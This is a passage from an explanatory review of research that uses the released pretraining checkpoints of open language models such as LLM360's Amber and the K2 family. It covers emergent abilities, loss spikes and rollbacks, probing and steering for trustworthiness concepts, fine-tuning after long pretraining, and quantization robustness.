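| Time needed to string 12 racquets | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Cost of a bet on eating oranges | 0 | 6 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Money left after a week's work | 2 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues call the first pattern emergent ability and the second disappearing ability, and describe both as preliminary. They picked these questions from a set of 1,319 for showing the pattern, so the table doesn't show how common it is. Three of the seven "disappearing" questions in the paper don't meet its stated limit of 10% correct in the last group. Neighbouring checkpoints have also learned mostly the same things, so the results from 20 of them aren't independent.

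The wrong answers suggest more than one cause. In the question about oranges, a late checkpoint calculated two fifths of 60 as 48 instead of 24, an arithmetic error. In the question about a week's work, the expected answer assumes seven working days, while the late model assumed five. Liu and colleagues note that five is arguably correct and may reflect better knowledge of how people live, in which case the model's better understanding lowered its score.

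The study stops at the end of the first stage, so it can't identify abilities that appeared only in the long-context stage. That stage extended the model's context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and used a data mix with 40% mathematics and 30% code. The learning rate also rose nearly sevenfold at the boundary, from 0.000015 to 0.0001, before falling to zero. A researcher could test the 20 checkpoints from this stage, but would have to separate the effects of these changes.

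Readers can do much of this work without downloading a model, because LLM360 published the outputs in two online galleries. The Prompt Gallery has the checkpoints' responses to a fixed set of prompts. The Evaluation Gallery covers 21 benchmarks and includes generated answers and the model's score for each option in multiple-choice questions. A reader can check whether a wrong answer came from poor reasoning or only from a format that the scoring program didn't recognise.

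The galleries also show that a single response proves little. Liu and colleagues compared five checkpoints' responses to a question about whether someone who is not Asian can be a good software engineer. The responses at checkpoints 42 and 132 challenged the premise, those at 57 and 198 repeated stereotypes, and the one at 360 rejected them. Someone who tested only checkpoints 132 and 198 would conclude that training had made the model more biased.

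### Benign and malignant loss spikes in K2 Diamond

A loss spike can look alarming and do no harm. At each training step, the algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss. Spikes usually come with very large gradients. K2 Diamond's training software used gradient clipping, which limits how far one step can move the model:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, 1/norm)

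Clipping limits the gradient's norm, or overall size, to 1. The software scales a gradient with a norm of 20 down to a twentieth of its size and leaves a gradient with a norm below 1 unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a spike benign when it has no significant effect on the model, and they think clipping is why these spikes are benign.

The spikes that Liu and colleagues called malignant lasted more than 100 steps, and some of the gradients during them were small. Clipping doesn't change small gradients, so the model could keep taking full-sized steps while its predictions were badly off. The researchers found these spikes destructive, so they returned to an earlier checkpoint and trained again from there.

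The training loss spiked twice. The first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, according to the page for the second set of spike checkpoints (LLM360, 2024). The team restarted from checkpoint 160. The second spike began on the restarted run at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints.

According to the paper, the team let training continue for "a few steps" after each spike so that others could study it. The batch size shows that it was far more:

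- One step used 2,040 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.18 million tokens.
- One checkpoint covered 1.4 trillion ÷ 360, or 3.89 billion tokens.
- One checkpoint was therefore about 930 steps.

The first spike lasted for about 31,600 steps and the second for about 7,400. At the run's average speed, the two branches took about 11 days. Liu and colleagues estimate that handling spikes added 30 days in total to about 100 days of training and used 129 megawatt-hours of electricity.

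The branches are more useful for research because they are long. For every spike checkpoint, LLM360 also uploaded the normal checkpoint with the same number, which has had the same amount of training. In the first spike, both descend from checkpoint 160. A researcher can run one benchmark on both, compare the answers question by question, and see whether the damage is general or limited to certain abilities. Comparing the weights layer by layer could show where the two runs separated. If the reported lengths are right, there should be three versions of each checkpoint from 187 to 194, one from each spike and one from the final run.

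Two controls would make such a comparison more convincing. The first is to compare the difference between the pair with the normal variation between neighbouring checkpoints, because two healthy runs from the same checkpoint would also drift apart. The second is to check in the logs whether the restarted run used the same text in the same order. If the team skipped some text, the pair differs in data as well as in the spike.

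Liu and colleagues give no scores for the checkpoint pairs when they discuss the spikes, so the word "destructive" is based on evaluations that the paper doesn't set out. LLM360 links to its own benchmark logs for the spike checkpoints, which are the obvious place to start checking the claim.

### Spikes in K2-Horizon

For K2-Horizon, the K2 Team identified loss spikes with the same formula it had used for K2-V2. The team divides the loss's rise above its recent median by its usual fluctuation, and counts a spike when the result exceeds 5. *K2-Horizon* also counts spikes on branches the team later discarded.

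| Run | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Share in first 40% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375B, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375B, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

In the first phase of the 375B run, 69% of the loss spikes occurred on discarded branches, so the finished model's history alone makes training look much more stable than it was.

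Most spikes in the earlier K2-V2 came in the first 40% of training. The K2 Team suspects that spikes continued later into K2-Horizon's training because the learning rate stayed at its peak. The 0.9B model is consistent with this explanation, since it was the only one with a falling learning rate and 91% of its spikes came early. But it also differed in size, data and training length, so the learning rate may not be the reason.

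Gradients gave almost no warning of loss spikes. In the 375B run, they were informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. Restarting didn't always help. Near step 199,540, five of the six attempts that got that far spiked at almost the same place, and the team got past it only by going back to step 196,000. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the software resumed from one checkpoint there more than forty times.

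The deepest rollback in the 375B run covered about as many tokens as K2 Diamond's first spike, 141 billion compared with 132 billion. The rollback spanned fewer steps (4,217 versus 31,600) because the 375B model used eight times as many tokens per step.

### One loss curve for four model sizes

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models differ nearly tenfold in size, and larger models reach a lower loss. To compare the shapes of their loss curves, the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of training. The four curves then nearly coincided.

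The division makes all four curves end at 1, but their agreement earlier in training is a real finding. It means the models had covered about the same fraction of their total improvement at each point in training. The K2 Team attributes this to scaling the training settings together with model size, in line with earlier work by Bergsma and colleagues. If the pattern holds for a new model, its developer could estimate the final loss partway through training. For example, if the shared curve is at 1.05 halfway through and the new model's loss is 2.1, its final loss should be about 2.1 ÷ 1.05, or 2.0.

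The 7B model had 43 rollbacks and the 3.7B model had one, yet their curves look alike, partly because the plot leaves out discarded branches and shows only every hundredth step. Similar curves also don't show that the models gained the same abilities at the same time. Near the end of pretraining, the 36B-A4B model was still 1.2 to 3.7 points behind the 32B model on four benchmarks. A researcher would have to test the checkpoints to find out when each ability appeared.

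### Agentic behaviour across training stages

The K2 Team also compares agentic behaviour, meaning how a model carries out long tasks with tools, across K2-Horizon's training stages. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the loss curves. At the start of mid-training, the team added the first examples of agents at work to the data, averaged several checkpoints, raised the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and began to lower the learning rate. A change in behaviour at that point could come from any of these.

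Some effects of later stages are clearer. Long tasks made the small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team gave the 3.7B and 7B models a short extra training stage on examples of their own loops. When the team trained the 0.9B model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, its outputs lost their variety. The team then alternated mathematics with coding.

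The published scores for the 3.7B and 7B models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, come from checkpoints saved after the loop repair. A researcher who tests an earlier checkpoint shouldn't expect to reproduce them.

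## Outside research that used the checkpoints

Besides measuring a model's answers with benchmarks, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of all 360 Amber checkpoints. They wanted to know when the model began to represent five concepts related to trustworthiness, and whether an intermediate checkpoint could help improve the finished model.

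### Probing for five concepts

For each concept, Qian and colleagues prepared a balanced set of labelled sentences.

| Concept | Source | What the labels separate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | True and false answers |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and harmless statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, with added examples from GPT-4 | Statements that violate privacy and statements that don't |
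| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped and other statements |
| Robustness | SST-2 | Original sentences and copies with the case of random letters changed |

The researchers ran every sentence through each checkpoint and recorded each layer's activations at the last token. They then trained a linear probe for each layer of each checkpoint. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and picks a label based on whether the sum is above or below zero. Amber has 32 layers and 360 checkpoints, so they trained 11,520 probes per dataset.

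Accuracy on held-out sentences rose at the start of training and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers, from about 12 to 18. Qian and colleagues conclude that Amber could already separate the concepts early in pretraining. They found the same pattern in the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter open model from the research institute Ai2.

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the rest of the model uses it. In Amber, the probes for true and false answers stayed accurate while the model's score on TruthfulQA drifted down.

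The labels also matter because the robustness probe can succeed just by detecting odd capital letters, while a robust model's answers stay the same despite them. For anyone repeating this test, it is also unclear how many letters to change, because the main text gives 5% and the appendix 20%.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) argues that probe accuracy levels off too early to show how a concept develops, and names the Amber study as an example. In OLMo-2 1B, probes for moral language reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, or roughly 8 billion tokens, and their accuracy barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. Part of this early success came from vocabulary. By step 1,000, probes began to separate sentences that differed in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". It took until about step 5,000 for them to separate sentences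 whose moral meaning depended on the whole sentence, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them.

More labelled data can also reveal improvement later in training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, with a million labels, the error of a truth probe on OLMo-3 7B fell by nearly half, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage, which lasted about 1.4 million steps. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the plateau in Amber may partly reflect the small dataset. The evidence supports the claim that the model began learning these concepts early, but doesn't show that it had finished learning them by the plateau.

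### Steering AmberChat with an earlier checkpoint

To test whether the information could affect a model's behaviour, Qian and colleagues used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations while it runs. They calculated each vector from examples with opposite labels, such as true and false answers:

steering vector = mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples

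new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The researchers applied the vectors to AmberChat, the version of Amber that LLM360 fine-tuned to follow instructions, at every step as it generated an answer. The number α sets the strength of the vectors. One vector came from `ckpt_179`, about halfway through pretraining, and another from AmberChat itself.

This table shows the results for the truthfulness vectors. The first row multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

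| Test | AmberChat | Vector from `ckpt_179` | Vector from AmberChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful × informative | 0.373 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| MMLU | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| StereoSet | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| SST-2 with altered letters | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.537 |
| ConfAIde | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| Toxic output (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

Qian and colleagues held back half of the 817 questions for the final test. The scores correspond to 298 truthful answers out of 407 with the `ckpt_179` vector, compared with 160 without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on true answers did much worse. Updating all the weights raised the combined score only to 0.406 and reduced the MMLU score to 0.236, below chance.

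Some of the new answers may be evasive instead of correct. The researchers kept the steering weak enough for the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to stay below 6. One sample answer, at a perplexity of 5.35, responds to a question about being hit by a falling penny with "you would not be able to answer this question". A judge could call that truthful because it makes no false claim about pennies. But the share of answers judged informative fell only from 0.948 to 0.934, so evasion probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, so people would need to read a sample to be sure.

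The loss of general ability from steering, which Qian and colleagues describe as slight, looks larger after correcting for guessing. AmberChat's corrected MMLU score falls from about 15% to about 11%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Steering with the `ckpt_179` vector reduced AmberChat's performance to chance on StereoSet, a two-way choice in this study, and removed about two thirds of its margin above chance on SST-2.

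A vector built for fairness had the opposite effect. Its `ckpt_179` version raised the StereoSet score from 0.538 to 0.580 but lowered the combined truthfulness score from 0.373 to 0.285. Anyone steering a model towards one of these goals therefore has to test the others as well.

The result from one checkpoint shows that a vector from the middle of pretraining can work in the finished model, but not that pretraining checkpoints generally supply better vectors. The `ckpt_179` vector gave 14 more truthful answers than AmberChat's own, a difference of 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. On fairness, AmberChat's own vector was marginally better, at 0.583. AmberChat began as a copy of Amber's weights, so it's not surprising that vectors from one also work in the other.

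Qian and colleagues also sampled checkpoints from different stages of training and found that those with more accurate probes tended to give more effective vectors, which makes `ckpt_179` less likely to be a special case. In OLMo, a vector from the 279th checkpoint raised the fine-tuned model's combined truthfulness score from 0.458 to 0.646. This confirms the gain in a second model family, but the OLMo results don't include a vector from the fine-tuned model for comparison.

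*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is better designed to support a general claim because it takes vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, the earliest at 4.2 billion training tokens, and 15 of Apertus-8B. A similar study of Amber could compare ten or more checkpoints and include random vectors of the same length, to separate the effect of the vector's direction from that of disturbing the model at all.

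### The "fitting" and "compression" phases

Qian and colleagues also looked for changes in what the layers retained from the text. They used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent:

I(X, Y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] dx dy

I(T, X) relates each layer's activations, T, to the first layer's activations, X, which stand in for the original text. I(T, Y) relates T to the labels, Y, such as "true" and "false".

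Mutual information is very hard to calculate for thousands of activations at once, so the researchers estimated it with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC = tr(K<sub>T</sub> H K<sub>Y</sub> H) / (n − 1)²

K<sub>T</sub> is a table of how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of the n sentences, and K<sub>Y</sub> is the same for the labels. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC is high when sentences with similar activations tend to have the same label. Replacing the labels with the first layer's activations gives the estimate of I(T, X).

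In Amber's released checkpoints, I(T, X) only fell, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found that it rose and then fell in other neural networks. Qian and colleagues suspected that the rise happened before Amber's first checkpoint. They used LLM360's code, settings and first data chunk to train a model from random weights, saving checkpoints more often.

With these extra checkpoints, the researchers found two phases. In the short "fitting" phase, I(T, X) and I(T, Y) both rose. In the much longer "compression" phase, I(T, X) fell while I(T, Y) generally kept rising. The researchers suggest that the model first learns to represent the text and then discards details irrelevant to the concepts.

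The rerun shows what LLM360's records make possible. It also shows how brief the first phase was, since the first chunk covers only about 0.3% of Amber's training. The new model may have started from different random weights. Comparing its last checkpoint with Amber's `ckpt_000` would show how closely the two runs match at that point.

The size of the activations may also be a problem. HSIC measures similarity relative to a chosen distance, called the kernel width. It is low when the activations are tiny compared with this width, because every pair of sentences looks alike, and also when they are huge, because no pair does. If the width stayed the same, growth in the activations during training could therefore make HSIC rise and then fall. Growth alone is less likely to explain why I(T, Y) kept rising after I(T, X) began to fall. Reblitz-Richardson found a related problem in OLMo-2 1B, where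 activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, which made the late layers look much more resistant to added noise than they were. Rescaling Amber's activations to the same average size at every checkpoint would test this explanation.

Qian and colleagues also tested the probes and steering vectors on OLMo, but not the two phases. Later, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reported a different sequence of three phases in OLMo and Pythia checkpoints, which *Logic Before Language* (2026) lists as warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. This doesn't refute the Amber result, because the three-phase study measures how activations spread across dimensions, not how much information they carry about the input or the labels.

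*Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compares the training of four models, including Amber, from a neuroscience perspective. It uses 18 Amber checkpoints, six of them from the very start of the series, and matches their token counts as closely as possible to those of checkpoints from OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and LLM-jp. The earliest Amber checkpoint comes after 3.5 billion tokens and the earliest from LLM-jp after 4.2 million, so LLM-jp is much better for studying the start of training. The paper numbers Amber's checkpoints from 1, so its checkpoint 1 appears to be `ckpt_000`.

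### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be pretrained for too long before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six checkpoints each from Amber, OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B on two instruction datasets and one dataset of images with text. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task, then tested general abilities as well.

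Springer and colleagues' main result comes from OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning on instructions, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the version with 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The larger OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. They plot the Amber results but don't report a point at which more pretraining began to hurt Amber's performance.

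Amber may have been trained on too little text to show the effect. Its training used fewer than 200 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at more than 2,000. Model size and training data could also matter, so the Amber results neither confirm the effect nor count strongly against it.

The list of Amber checkpoints also contains errors. Springer and colleagues list `ckpt_040`, `ckpt_102`, `ckpt_244`, `ckpt_306`, `ckpt_358` and `ckpt_410`, but the series ends at `ckpt_359`. `ckpt_410` may be the final model, mislabeled. The token counts for the other five are about an eighth too low. For example, `ckpt_244` is listed at 0.75 trillion tokens but comes after about 0.86 trillion. These errors shift the points along the plots without changing their order, so they wouldn't hide a clear trend.

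A more serious problem is that the learning rate falls across the Amber checkpoints as the amount of text grows. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, ending every run at a learning rate of zero. When fine-tuned with the same settings, the models with more pretraining still lost more of their earlier ability. These runs are better evidence for the general claim than the Amber checkpoints.

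### Quantization during training

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied another change that developers make after pretraining. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make its predictions worse. The researchers reduced checkpoints from Amber and five other model families to 3 and 4 bits, and measured the damage as a relative increase in loss:

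quantization error = (loss after quantization ÷ loss before) − 1

If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, the error is 0.05. In all six families, the error grew as the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 gives the clearest evidence that the amount of training text isn't the main cause. Its error stayed fairly steady through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall. In the team's own experiments, models with 160 million parameters ended with similar errors whether they trained on 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

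Amber follows the general trend but has an unusual, sharp jump in error after 4-bit quantization, at a point where its ordinary loss rises briefly and recovers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues plot the jump but don't state its size, and they couldn't identify the cause.

Restarting without optimizer states can disturb the weights even if the loss soon recovers, so a researcher could check whether the jump coincides with a restart in Amber's training logs. The change in the precision of Amber's saved weights is a less likely cause, because rounding to 4 bits is far coarser than rounding to BF16.
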